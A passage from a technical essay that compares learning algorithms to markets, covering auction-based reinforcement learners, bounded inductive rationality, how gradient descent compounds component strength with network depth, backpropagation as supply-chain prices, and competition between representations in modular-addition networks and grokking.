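Suppose acting is worth 8 to a component and its strongest rival bids 6. The component pays the rival's bid of 6 whether it bids 7, 8 or 20, and if it bids below 6 it misses a profit of 2. If the rival bids 9, the component would lose 1 by winning. Bidding 8 is therefore best whatever the rival bids.

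The difficulty is that a component's value for winning depends on later auctions. It equals the immediate reward plus the next winning bid, which Chang and colleagues discount slightly because it comes later. They proved that when every component bids its true long-run value, none can gain by changing its bid alone, which makes these bids a Nash equilibrium. A component's long-run value is the total reward to expect if it acts now and the best components act afterwards. If all components bid this value, the learner as a whole acts optimally.

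The theorem assumes that all other components bid their true values, now and at later steps. It doesn't show that components will learn to do so, and worse equilibria exist. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the worse component keeps control.

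Second-price payments can also fail to conserve money. If the top bids are 9 and 6, the previous owner receives 9 but the buyer pays only 6, so the sale creates 3 units of money. The buyer could raise its bid without paying more, which would mislead earlier components about the value of reaching that state. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They fix it by giving every component a clone that can perform the same action. In the truthful equilibrium the clones bid the same amount, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and the payments balance.

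Clones also add competition, but in theory the bad equilibrium remains, because one clone could bid 100 while all the other components bid 0. But in the main experiments, both clones used the same neural network to choose their bids, so they couldn't learn such different strategies.

The bids in these experiments were partly random, so even clones rarely bid the same amount. Chang and colleagues therefore compared several payment rules. In one task, the learner had to move right along a chain of six positions to reach a reward. Without clones, it failed to find the best policy under any rule. When the seller received the highest bid but the buyer paid the second-highest, bubbles appeared even with clones, and the component for moving left outbid the one for moving right. The learner improved fastest with clones and a rule under which the buyer paid the seller the second-highest bid.

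That rule conserves money, but without clones a component can still profit while reducing what the learner earns. In another task, the best policy is to alternate between positions A and B, earning 0.5 per step. At A, the "left" component earns 0.5 and moves to B, while the "right" component earns 0.3 and stays. At B, "right" earns 0.5 and returns to A, but "left" leads to endless losses, so it bids 0. That is the second-highest bid at B, so "left" receives nothing for getting the learner there. Without discounting, "left" therefore bids only 0.5 at A. "Right" bids 0.8, because it earns 0.3 for staying and can then sell A to itself for 0.5. "Right" wins every time, and the learner stays at A, earning 0.3 per step. A clone of "right" would fix this by raising the second-highest bid at B.

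The auction-based learner showed its clearest practical advantage in a navigation task, when the researchers moved the reward from one goal to another. It adapted faster than a conventional learner that chose among the same pre-trained skills. Fewer of its weights changed, and they changed less, which suggests that its parts could adjust separately. These results are averages over only three runs.

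### Promises and tests

A component could still bid a lot based on a wrong estimate. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) set out what a learner should do about such estimates. The learner faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The learner also estimates the reward it will get.

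The criterion has two parts. First, the learner's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner estimates, the learner must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The learner may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

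An auction meets both requirements. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Its bid becomes the learner's estimate. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for hypothesis i. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so one that has lost all its money will eventually get another test.

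Suppose hypothesis 1 always promises a reward of 0.5 and delivers it, while hypothesis 2 always promises 1 and delivers nothing. Hypothesis 2 must save slightly more than 0.5 to outbid hypothesis 1, and it loses all of that each time it wins. Its allowance is enough for about seven wins in the first million rounds and about ten in the first billion. The learner never stops following hypothesis 2 entirely, but the average reward lost per round by doing so keeps falling.

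The main guarantee is about options certain to give at least a known reward. If a quick calculation can identify such an option and its guaranteed reward in every round, the learner's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those guarantees. The proof considers a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly the guaranteed reward. Because the option always gives at least that much, the learner can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, the learner's estimate is always at least the guaranteed reward. The learner can't keep overestimating its reward, so it must receive at least that much on average.

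A similar result covers rewards that only look random. Suppose one option gives a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π and another gives a known reward. If the learner can't predict the digits, it learns to choose the known reward when that is above 0.5 and the digit when the known reward is below 0.5. The set of hypotheses includes many that recommend the digit and promise 0.49, 0.499 and so on. Much as with the clones in the second-price auction, a hypothesis that promises too little loses to a near-copy that promises more.

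Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion is not a regret bound. The learner sees only the reward for the option it chose, and the other option's reward may depend on that choice. For example, one option might pay a certain 0.5, while the other pays 1 only if the learner's program picks the first. A learner that doesn't randomise will always earn at least 0.5 less than the better option in hindsight. The criterion requires it only to learn to take the 0.5.

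Like the criterion for logical induction, the guarantee holds only in the limit. With the allowance above, hypothesis 1,000 would need about e^500,000 rounds to save 0.5, however good its advice. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would cut this to about 60 billion rounds. However, the total allowance caps how much the learner can overestimate its rewards, and over a million rounds the larger allowance would raise that cap from about 24 to 3,300. The learner also needs more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could predict the learner's choice, promise 1 and always recommend something else, so the learner would never test it.

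### Dividing the world into goods

In both the Hayek machine and Chang and colleagues' learner, one component at a time owns the whole world. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, a 2025 proposal by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh, calls this arrangement a deep market and generalises it slightly. Agents still pay the previous owner, but the current owner may also pay a small rent so that it can't keep the world forever for free. "Consumers" who bid for desirable states can replace the fixed reward.

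The proposal introduces a wide market, which divides the world into goods. Many agents act at once, and each transforms only the goods it owns. An agent that turns one unit of ore into two units of iron needs to know only the price of iron. If iron sells for 3, the agent can pay up to 6 for the ore. Prices pass back from consumers through each stage of production. The proposal uses a related construction to recast a neural network as a market.

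When the world is divided so that agents see only part of it, it is also unclear which part of its true state each one owns. The Hayek machine avoided this problem by giving everything to one owner. The proposal leaves it open and assumes that some algorithm can find prices at which all the goods sell, although finding such prices is often intractable. It reports no experiments and lists convergence and optimality as open problems. In the Hayek machine, even a small change to the ownership rules stopped the programs from cooperating, so a wide market may work only if someone can define these property rights precisely.

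## Gradient descent in a neural network

A neural network passes its input through layers that multiply it by adjustable numbers called weights, which need not sum to 1. Gradient descent trains the network by changing every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, with larger changes where the loss is steeper. The network has no explicit list of hypotheses and no auction, but a component of it may still act as a hypothesis in the sense that it makes its own contribution to the output. The number that scales this contribution is the component's strength, w. In a market of Kelly bettors, a rich bettor gains more from a good bet than a poor bettor does, so wealth compounds. Whether strength also compounds depends on the network's depth.

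### Depth and compounding

If a single weight w sets a component's strength, each step of gradient descent changes w in proportion to −∂Loss/∂w. Two equally useful components with strengths of 0.001 and 1 therefore grow by the same amount.

Suppose instead that the contribution passes through L layers, each of which multiplies it by the same number u, so that w = u^L. Gradient descent now adjusts u. With infinitely small steps, a limit called gradient flow, the chain rule gives du/dt = −L u^(L−1) ∂Loss/∂w. The strength changes L u^(L−1) times as fast as u, so

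dw/dt = −L² w^(2−2/L) ∂Loss/∂w.

Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, derived this equation with the loss rescaled to remove the factor L². If the layers have separate weights that start out equal, the factor is L and the exponent is the same.

At L = 1 the exponent is 0, so growth does not depend on size. At L = 2 the exponent is 1, so growth is proportional to size, as in a market. At L = 3 it is 4/3, and it approaches 2 in very deep networks.

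One example network has two components, A and B, that multiply the same input. Training stops when their strengths add up to 1. The slope of the loss is always the same for both, so they are equally useful. A starts with a strength of 0.001 and B with 0.008, so B initially produces 89% of the output. In a second version, A's input is 1.5 times as large, which makes A 1.5 times as useful and lowers B's initial share to 84%.

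| Depth | Growth per unit of slope | B's final share if equally useful | B's final share if A is 1.5 times as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 1 | 50% | 31% |
| L = 2 | 4w | 89% | 42% |
| L = 3 | 9w^(4/3) | 99.5% | 98% |

At L = 2, equally useful components keep their original shares, like two bettors with the same beliefs. At L = 3, B's early lead widens even when A is equally useful or 1.5 times as useful as B. The gap narrows only if A is more than twice as useful. A Bayesian mixture can also start with most of its weight on the wrong hypothesis, but the better hypothesis gains weight from the first day.

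Gissin and colleagues studied components that each have a target strength. In deep networks, components with large targets finish growing before those with small targets have grown much. Suppose one target is 25% larger than another, and we want the larger component to reach 90% of its target before the smaller one reaches 10% of its own. Solving their equations for this case shows that both components must start at about a billionth of the smaller target in a network with two layers, but only about a thousandth in one with three. Such staged learning is therefore much more likely in networks with three or more layers.

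These components are simpler than those of a real network, but the same equation also applies to a larger linear network whose layers are matrices, if every layer starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. It then describes how strongly the network responds to each of several patterns in the input.

### The starting point and the optimiser

The formula assumes that a component's layers start equal. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) gives a more general result for two layers. If the strength w is the product of two weights m and u, gradient flow never changes the difference λ = m² − u², and w grows at a rate of √(4w² + λ²) per unit of slope. If m starts at 1 and u at 0.001, λ is almost 1, so this rate is nearly constant until w gets close to one half. If both start at 0.03, λ is zero and the rate is proportional to w from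 the beginning. Two networks with the same layers can therefore differ in whether strength compounds, depending on their starting weights.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction per step. It also shrinks λ, which pushes a two-layer network towards proportional growth. Weight decay can affect which components survive, much as consumption could decide which of the economists' traders survived. At L = 2, weight decay removes the same fraction of every component's strength, and growth is proportional too, so size makes no difference. At L = 3, small components grow proportionally more slowly but shrink just as fast. With a slope of 1 and a decay rate of 0.5, A's layer weight of 0.1 falls while B's of 0.2 rises, so A dies out even though it is as useful as B.

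The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, matters even more. Many networks are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. As a stand-in for Adam, Jacobs and colleagues use sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the slope only to choose the direction. The exponent in the growth formula is then 1 − 1/L, which is below 1 at any depth. In the example with equally useful components, B's final share would be 54% at L = 2 and 59% at L = 3, so its early lead mostly disappears. Because the slope's steepness has no effect, a more useful component doesn't grow any faster, whereas in an ordinary market some successful bets earn more than others.

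Jacobs and colleagues also fine-tuned an image classifier already trained on other pictures. With a very small learning rate, plain gradient descent reached 19% accuracy and Adam reached 95%. With a well-chosen learning rate, plain gradient descent reached 94%. The gap at the very small learning rate is what we would expect if weak components grow very slowly under plain gradient descent, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

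### When training is exactly mirror descent

At L = 2, proportional growth is the multiplicative update that mirror descent produces with the KL divergence. Other depths correspond to other divergences. *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent* (Amid and Warmuth, 2020) gives the condition under which gradient descent on one set of numbers amounts to mirror descent on another. For a single strength w that depends on a weight u, the square of dw/du must equal the rate at which mirror descent would move w per unit of slope. For the multiplicative update, that rate is w. If w = u²/4, then dw/du is u/2, and its square is u²/4, which equals w.

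This equivalence is weaker than the identity between Kelly betting and Bayes' rule, for three reasons.

Total strength isn't fixed. A and B competed only because they shared a target. If each had its own target, both could grow without limiting each other. Amid and Warmuth have to add a projection to every step to keep the total at 1, and ordinary training doesn't include that projection.

The equivalence is also exact only for infinitely small steps. If the slope is −1 and the step size is 1, the multiplicative update multiplies w by 2.72, while gradient descent on u multiplies it by 2.25. With a step size of 0.1, the factors are 1.105 and 1.103. *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) notes that the two methods differ for any finite step. Amid and Warmuth had already acknowledged this but added that the two stay close in many important cases, as shown by proofs that both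 methods have the same regret bounds.

The most serious limitation is that components in a real network share weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that gradient flow is mirror descent if following the slope for one strength and then another leads to the same weights as following them in the reverse order. This condition always holds when components share no weights. A market maker needs the same path independence to have a cost function.

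Suppose two components have strengths a² and ab, so they share the weight a. Initially a = 1 and b = 0. One batch of data rewards the first component until a has doubled. Another rewards the second component for a fixed time, which would turn (1, 0) into (1.25, 0.75). If the first batch comes first, the network ends with a = 2.5 and b = 1.5, so the second component's strength is 3.75. In the other order, it ends with a = 2.5 and b = 0.75, so that strength is 1.875. The total rewards are the same in both orders, so a path-independent market maker, whose prices depend only on those totals, could not produce both results as prices.

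Li and colleagues proved that this problem rules out any mirror-descent description of matrix factorisation, a basic model in which the network learns a matrix U and outputs U multiplied by its own transpose. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) looks for weaker conditions, under which the strengths still follow their own rule, though not necessarily mirror descent. So for most networks, the multiplicative market is at best an approximation.

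### Shares set by a softmax

Some networks use shares that sum to 1, for example to decide how much each of several sub-networks contributes. They usually store a number zᵢ, called a logit, for each component and turn these numbers into shares wᵢ with the softmax function. Hanson's market maker also sets its prices with softmax, so one might expect gradient descent on the logits to follow Bayes' rule.

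Let ℓᵢ be the log loss of component i and ℓ̄ the average loss, weighted by the shares. The continuous version of Bayes' rule changes the logarithm of each share at the rate −(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄). If a network minimises the average loss by gradient flow on the logits, they change at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = −wᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄).

The extra factor wᵢ means that a tiny weight barely changes, however well its component predicts. Suppose there are two components and the better one's loss is lower by 1. If the better one starts with 1% of the weight, Bayes' rule brings it to half after 4.6 units of time, while gradient flow on the logits takes 54. If it starts with 0.1%, the times are 6.9 and 506. Under gradient flow, a small weight grows at a rate proportional to its square. The depth formula reaches that exponent of 2 only in the limit of infinitely many layers.

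If the network instead minimises the log loss of its combined forecast, gradient descent changes each logit in proportion to the component's Bayesian posterior minus its current share. In the rain example, A and B start at 0.5 each, and Bayes' rule would give A 0.667 after a rainy day. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises A's logit by 0.167 and lowers B's by the same amount, which moves A's share towards the Bayesian posterior but only as far as 0.583.

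### Gradients as prices

A different market reading is based on how a network computes its gradients rather than on how its components grow. Backpropagation works backwards from the output through the layers, using the chain rule to find how much the output would improve if each intermediate value, or activation, rose slightly. John Wentworth (2018) pointed out in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* that prices in a supply chain follow the same calculation.

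In a short version of Wentworth's plastics example, one company makes 2√x units of ethylene from x units of natural gas. Another makes 4√y plastic containers from y units of ethylene, and each container sells for 1. With 4 units of gas, the chain produces 4 units of ethylene and 8 containers. One more unit of ethylene would add about 1 container, so the second company will pay up to 1 for it. One more unit of gas would add about half a unit of ethylene, so it is worth 0.5. Backpropagation through the two formulas gives the same two numbers.

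The argument assumes that companies maximise profit, take prices as given and have already reached equilibrium. Wentworth adds that away from equilibrium the market behaves like an unusual variant of gradient descent, not like backpropagation.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* extends the result to markets with many goods. If an agent knows what its outputs will sell for, it can use the chain rule to calculate how much to offer for each input. But companies use up their inputs, while a network copies its activations. Two buyers of ethylene split the supply and pay the same price per unit, whereas two neurons that read the same activation each receive the full activation, and backpropagation adds up its value to both.

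*price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a follow-up post by one of that paper's authors, extends the analysis to training. It treats each layer as a firm that buys the previous layer's activations and sells its own, and proves that if every firm adjusts its weights to increase its own profit at the posted prices, the result is ordinary gradient descent. For example, a unit with inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and 1 outputs 7. If the output's price is 0.50, raising the first weight by 0.01 raises output by 0.02 and revenue by 0.01. The slope of revenue with respect to that weight is therefore 1, the same value backpropagation gives.

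This market has traders, goods and prices, but wealth has no role in it. At the posted prices, the unit above earns 3.50 from its output. It buys 2 of one input at 1.50 and 1 of the other at 0.50, so it pays 3.50 and makes no profit. Every standard ReLU unit, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, also breaks even when active, as long as we count any constant term as an input. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (2026) states a matching conservation law, under which the sum of weight times slope is the same for the connections into a hidden unit as for those out of it. Without profit, no unit can accumulate wealth that would give it more influence than another. The follow-up post lists the role of wealth as an open question.

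An older proposal, *Cortical prediction markets* (2014), treats single neurons as the traders. It shows that each neuron maximises a proper scoring rule under a simplified version of standard models of how brain cells learn, and it adds a mechanism for passing incentives backwards. A neuron's expected score is therefore highest when its reports are accurate, but the result depends on the simplified learning rule and does not automatically carry over to gradient descent.

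### Is the likeness too cheap?

One reader of Wentworth's post said they were suspicious of claims that one system "is basically just" another, such as the claim that the brain is just a prediction engine. There is good reason for suspicion here, because the chain rule applies to any calculation with differentiable steps. We could also assign prices to the intermediate values in a weather model or a bridge design. Economists call almost any derivative of this kind a "shadow price".

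The same reader still thought the post was valuable because it replaced a vague comparison with a derivation that others can check. That defence is fair, since the derivation shows which assumptions matter, and working through its details let us see the difference between copying an activation and using up a good. It also shows that little follows from the comparison. Prices measure how a small change in an activation would affect the loss, which anyone training the network already knows. The depth formula, unlike the prices, predicts which components will end up with influence, at least in simple networks.

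### Rewriting the traders

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* also proves that for any fully connected ReLU network, there is an auction-based market with an identical forward pass (the calculation from input to output). The goods are the activations, and each agent's only action is to apply one fixed set of weights for one layer. The proof gives money only to the agents whose weights match the network's, so no other agents can bid and the matching agent wins the auction at each layer.

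The theorem is true, but the market in it doesn't select anything, because whoever sets it up has already chosen the winners. The paper states that the equivalence doesn't extend to training. Its market learns by moving money between agents whose weights never change, so it can reach a new set of weights only if some agent already has them. A layer with just 100 weights, each limited to ten possible values, would need 10¹⁰⁰ agents to cover every case. Gradient descent keeps one version of the layer and edits it. The paper acknowledges that listing agents blindly is less efficient than following gradients, and suggests letting each agent also train its own weights by backpropagation.

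The main difference between training a network and running a market is that a market only reweights fixed hypotheses, while gradient descent also changes the hypotheses themselves. Suppose a network contains the two rain forecasters and can adjust both their shares and their forecasts, all stored as logits. After a rainy day, a gradient step of size 0.1 raises the combined forecast from 0.6 by about 0.0068. Roughly half of this increase comes from moving weight from B to A, and the other half from raising the two forecasts. B's forecast rises by more than twice as much as A's, whereas in a market B would lose money and its forecast would stay the same.

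Training can correct the combined forecast by changing the forecasters, without changing their shares. If the shares stay at one half each and it rains on 70% of days, gradient flow moves A's forecast from 0.8 to about 0.85 and B's from 0.4 to about 0.55. The average is then 0.7, which matches the frequency of rain. Under Bayes' rule, all the weight would have moved to A, and the combined forecast would have stayed at 0.8. A's own forecast becomes less accurate under gradient flow because training improves the combined forecast, not each part. Knowing which forecaster was better at the start would not have let us predict any of this. The market's regret bound doesn't help either, because it compares the learner with fixed hypotheses, and both forecasters changed.

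Some networks do keep their components nearly fixed. Li and colleagues describe two regimes that depend on the size of the starting weights. With large starting weights, the network's internal features barely change, and training mostly adjusts how much each one contributes. Those contributions also change little relative to their starting scale, so their growth hardly compounds. With small starting weights, the contributions can compound, but the features usually change as well. A network can have both fixed traders and compounding wealth if each component has its own weights and a fixed input, as in the two-component example. Most other networks lack at least one of the two.

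## Competing representations in a network that learns arithmetic

A network that learns modular addition comes close to having both fixed traders and compounding wealth. Researchers can list its possible representations before training and measure the strength of each during training.

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. If p is 59, for example, 40 + 30 = 11.

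### Adding numbers on a circle

A network can solve this task by placing the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle, 6.1 degrees apart. The number 40 is at 244 degrees and 30 is at 183. Adding the angles gives 427 degrees, the same direction as 67 degrees, which is the position of 11. The numbers could also go around the circle twice, with consecutive numbers 12.2 degrees apart, or k times, where k is the frequency. There are 29 distinct frequencies for p = 59, because k and 59 − k give the same circle in opposite directions.

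*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a trained two-layer network uses these circles. Each neuron settles on a single frequency k. Given inputs x and y, it changes the score of every possible answer j by an amount that includes cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p), which is highest when j is correct. It also adds noise, most of which cancels across neurons.

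A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one. With p = 59, their cosines are 1 and 0.994. If the network splits the same total strength equally between frequencies 1 and 8, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.84. In a test by He and colleagues with p = 23 and 128 neurons, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and almost zero with all 11. The network therefore needs several frequencies together to reach a low loss, whereas a Bayesian mixture usually ends up with one hypothesis.

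### Which frequencies survive

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared frequencies to species competing for limited resources. For p = 59, the network stored an embedding of 128 trainable values for each number and passed the embeddings of the two inputs to further layers. A Fourier transform splits the table of embeddings into 29 circles, one per frequency, and the squared size of each circle is its signal. All 29 signals started out similar, but during training all but three to five shrank almost to zero.

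To test whether the initial embedding determines which frequencies survive, Ding and colleagues trained a network 50 times from each of ten initial embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training data. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. When they changed one frequency's initial signal by hand, that frequency nearly always survived if its signal was set far above the others and rarely did if it was set far below. This is good evidence that a stronger initial signal makes a frequency more likely to survive, although it doesn't guarantee survival in any particular run.

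The initial gradient, which they measured as the change in signal over the first few steps, also helped predict survival. A simple classifier that used both measures separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is 83% to 90% accurate, so the classifier's score means little unless its data contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

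Ding and colleagues kept only the frequency that had finished strongest in an earlier run, set all the others to zero, and retrained the network. Several of the zeroed frequencies grew back, and the network finished with four circles. When they kept the two strongest frequencies, the network solved the task with just those two, but when they kept two chosen at random, it finished with at least three.

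### The ecological equations and a wealth update

The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how species affect each other's numbers. For prey x and predators y, they give dx/dt = αx − βxy, where the product xy represents encounters between the two. Ding and colleagues fitted a version with 29 species to the recorded signals. It matched the growth rates almost perfectly, but it had 464 coefficients for each frequency, and errors built up when they used it to reconstruct a whole training run. They then dropped the products, which left

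dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ.

This simpler equation reproduced the first 1,000 steps well, even with most of its coefficients set to zero. For comparison, the continuous version of Bayes' rule given earlier is

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(ℓ̄ − ℓᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is a hypothesis's log loss and ℓ̄ the weighted average. The two equations have little in common:

| | Wealth under Bayes' rule | Signal of a frequency |
|---|---|---|
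| Growth from zero | Impossible | Possible, through bᵢ or the other signals |
| Total | Always 1 | Not fixed |
| Price | All traders face the same market average | None, as each pair has its own coefficient |
| Payment | One trader's loss is a gain for others | If aᵢⱼ is negative, j slows i, but j need not gain what i loses |

Some of the fitted coefficients are positive, so two frequencies can also help each other grow.

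Multiplying out the wealth update gives −ℓᵢwᵢ + wᵢΣⱼℓⱼwⱼ, which contains products of two traders' wealth. The original ecological equations could therefore have described a market, but Ding and colleagues removed the product terms this required. Removing them doesn't prove that the products are absent. Even the linear equation has up to 870 coefficients, fitted separately to each run, so it summarises a completed run and doesn't predict a new one.

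The limited resource depends on embedding size and weight decay, so it isn't a fixed supply of money either. More frequencies survived when the embedding was larger, and fewer survived when weight decay was stronger. Without weight decay, they all survived and the network failed to generalise. Weight decay works more like a tax, because it shrinks every signal without transferring the lost strength to the others.

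### Frequencies inside one neuron

He and colleagues derived their equations from gradient descent instead of fitting them to data. At the start of training, each neuron contains a mixture of frequencies. Each frequency has an input strength α, an output strength β and a misalignment δ, which measures how badly the input and output waves fit together. For small starting weights and neurons that square their input, each frequency initially follows

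dα/dt = 2pαβ cos δ and dβ/dt = pα² cos δ,

while δ moves towards zero. Larger and better-aligned frequencies grow faster. If all frequencies in a neuron start with equal strength, He and colleagues proved that the best-aligned one will very probably come to dominate.

Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned and α is √2 times β for both. Then the growth rate of each frequency's output strength, β, is proportional to β². If the two output strengths start at 0.0010 and 0.0011, the smaller is only about 0.01 when the larger reaches 0.1, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. A frequency's contribution to the output, α²β, is a product of three factors, and it grows at the rate the depth formula gives for three layers.

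This fits what Ding and colleagues saw, because alignment affects a frequency's initial gradient. But the frequencies do not interact in these equations. If we deleted the eventual winner, the others would grow exactly as before, at least while all the strengths are small. They compete only in the sense that some grow faster than others, so nothing in the equations corresponds to a price or a payment.

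### Neurons that share an error

Neurons can affect each other by reducing the same error. Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, studied networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Pinson describes three processes:

- **Alignment:** a neuron's incoming weights turn towards a target direction that depends on the data.
- **Unlocking:** as the neuron gets close to that direction, its weights start to grow quickly.
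- **Racing:** the neurons that arrive first reduce the error, which slows the growth of the rest.

For a group of neurons with the same target, the equation is

da/dt = λg cos θ × a,

where a is the size of a neuron's incoming weights times that of its outgoing weights, λ is the learning rate, θ is the angle to the target and g is the strength of the remaining error signal.

Suppose λg is 1 and two neurons start at 0.0001, one with a cosine of 0.9 and the other with 0.6. After 10 units of time, they reach 0.81 and 0.04. If the error then disappears, both stop growing. The slower neuron's share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 5%, but it has lost nothing to the faster one and is 400 times larger than when it started.

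These shares follow the replicator equation exactly, as shares do whenever each quantity grows in proportion to its size. In that sense the race is a wealth update, with cos θ in place of a trader's success. The regret bound doesn't carry over, though, because cos θ measures how well a neuron fits the error left by the whole network, not how well it predicts on its own. Selection also stops once the error is gone, whereas a bettor with worse forecasts keeps losing money. Strong neurons hold back weak ones, but this isn't manipulation, because neurons have no model of training.

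Pinson uses the race to explain the lottery ticket hypothesis, a 2019 proposal that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task almost as well if trained alone. The winners form that subnetwork, and pruning can remove the losers. The theory also implies that complex data should make a network harder to prune, because the neurons divide into more races with fewer neurons in each.

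Pinson tested this on 250 neurons and small sets of photographs. With very small starting weights and 200 images, a neuron's alignment after 500 steps predicted its final size well. Merging nearly identical neurons left 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With ordinary starting weights, alignment was still informative, but the neurons could no longer be merged without harm. With 2,000 images, the exponential growth was even less clear. These results agree with the theory, although Pinson inferred from the neurons' sizes how easy the networks would be to prune.

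Early predictions can fail for two reasons. Some groups of neurons start competing much later than others, so pruning at a fixed time might remove them before they start. Target directions can also move once the error falls, so some neurons that were losing might still win. All of these predictions follow from the gradient equations, without treating the network as a market.

### What removes a neuron

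In some networks, most of the selection happens after this early race. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a network on addition modulo 31 with the Adam optimiser and weight decay. They measured the effective number of neurons in its first hidden layer, which is 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. It was still about 255 when the network first fitted its training data, and fell to about 154 later, as the network learned to answer new examples.

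Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron's gradient was the same size. The effective number rose to 254, and the network still used the circular method, but its test accuracy was 97.6% instead of 99.8%. Adjusting each neuron's weight decay to match its gradient, without changing the gradients, had almost the same effect. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay, the neurons stayed as unequal as before.

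A neuron's survival therefore depended on whether its own gradient could offset its weight decay. In market terms, neurons failed because their income didn't cover their tax, and no other neuron received what they lost. The same condition held in a language model with 30 million parameters, where balancing the decay reduced the share of nearly unused units from 24% to 1.3%.

How far a network can be pruned also depends on this balance. Sager and colleagues could remove the smallest 62% of neurons from the ordinary network before its test accuracy fell below 90%, but only 20% from the equalised one. However, the ordinary network learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the equalised one, largely because it could use its previously unused neurons.

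### Memorising and general circuits

A network groks if it memorises its training data and then, after much more training, suddenly learns to answer new examples. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) attributes this to competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Each circuit is an internal mechanism that turns an input into scores for the possible answers. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the general circuit can produce equally high scores with smaller weights, so weight decay penalises it less.

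The circuits interact because they reduce the same loss. Suppose there are 113 possible answers and the correct one scores 5 points higher than each of the others. The gradient that pushes its score up is 0.43. If the general circuit raises the lead to 10 points, that gradient falls to 0.005. The training data now reinforces the memorising circuit 85 times less, while weight decay keeps shrinking its weights.

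Varma and colleagues describe this as a reallocation of weight size from one circuit to the other. But in their simulation the total size of the weights falls as the general circuit takes over, so weight size is closer to a running cost than to wealth that one circuit pays the other. A betting market wouldn't predict grokking, because both circuits fit the training data, and if they give the same probabilities, neither can win money from the other. Only the difference in running cost decides which circuit takes over, much as different savings rates decided which traders survived in Blume and Easley's economy.

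Varma and colleagues used the theory to make several predictions before running their experiments. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the general circuit needs the same size of weights for any amount of data, so below some critical dataset size, memorising should need smaller weights than the general circuit. A network that has already grokked should therefore go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset smaller than this. They confirmed this in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Test accuracy fell sharply near the critical size, and the strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, as they had predicted. They also looked for networks that stop partway and found at least six clear cases in 200 runs, though the theory allowed this outcome but did not require it.

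These successful predictions are much stronger evidence than a curve fitted to past runs. They rely on gradient descent, weight decay and the relative efficiency of the two circuits, and don't require comparing the circuits to traders.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) treat grokking as a race between memorising and learning the rule. They timed small transformers learning modular division and, separately, memorising random answers containing the same amount of information. Larger models memorise faster, so grokking should begin at the size where memorising becomes quicker than learning the rule. Across ten primes, the predicted starting sizes were ranked almost perfectly but were about 48% too high.

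A formula fitted to primes up to 139 then predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found models that did at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The prediction was roughly right, even though the formula assumes the two processes don't affect each other. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar race between circuits that use a prompt in different ways.

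Competition between circuits can't be the whole explanation of grokking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) cites a network that grokked under plain gradient descent with no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their account doesn't fully explain such cases and suggest that gradient descent itself may be biased towards more efficient circuits. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) discusses another explanation, in which the weights move slowly because gradients are small once the training loss is low.

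There may not be two separate circuits. He et al. found that a network that has just memorised its data already contains a rough version of the circular solution, which weight decay later refines by removing stray frequencies. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and concludes that grokking only connects memorised facts to an existing circuit.

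### Neuron, frequency or circuit

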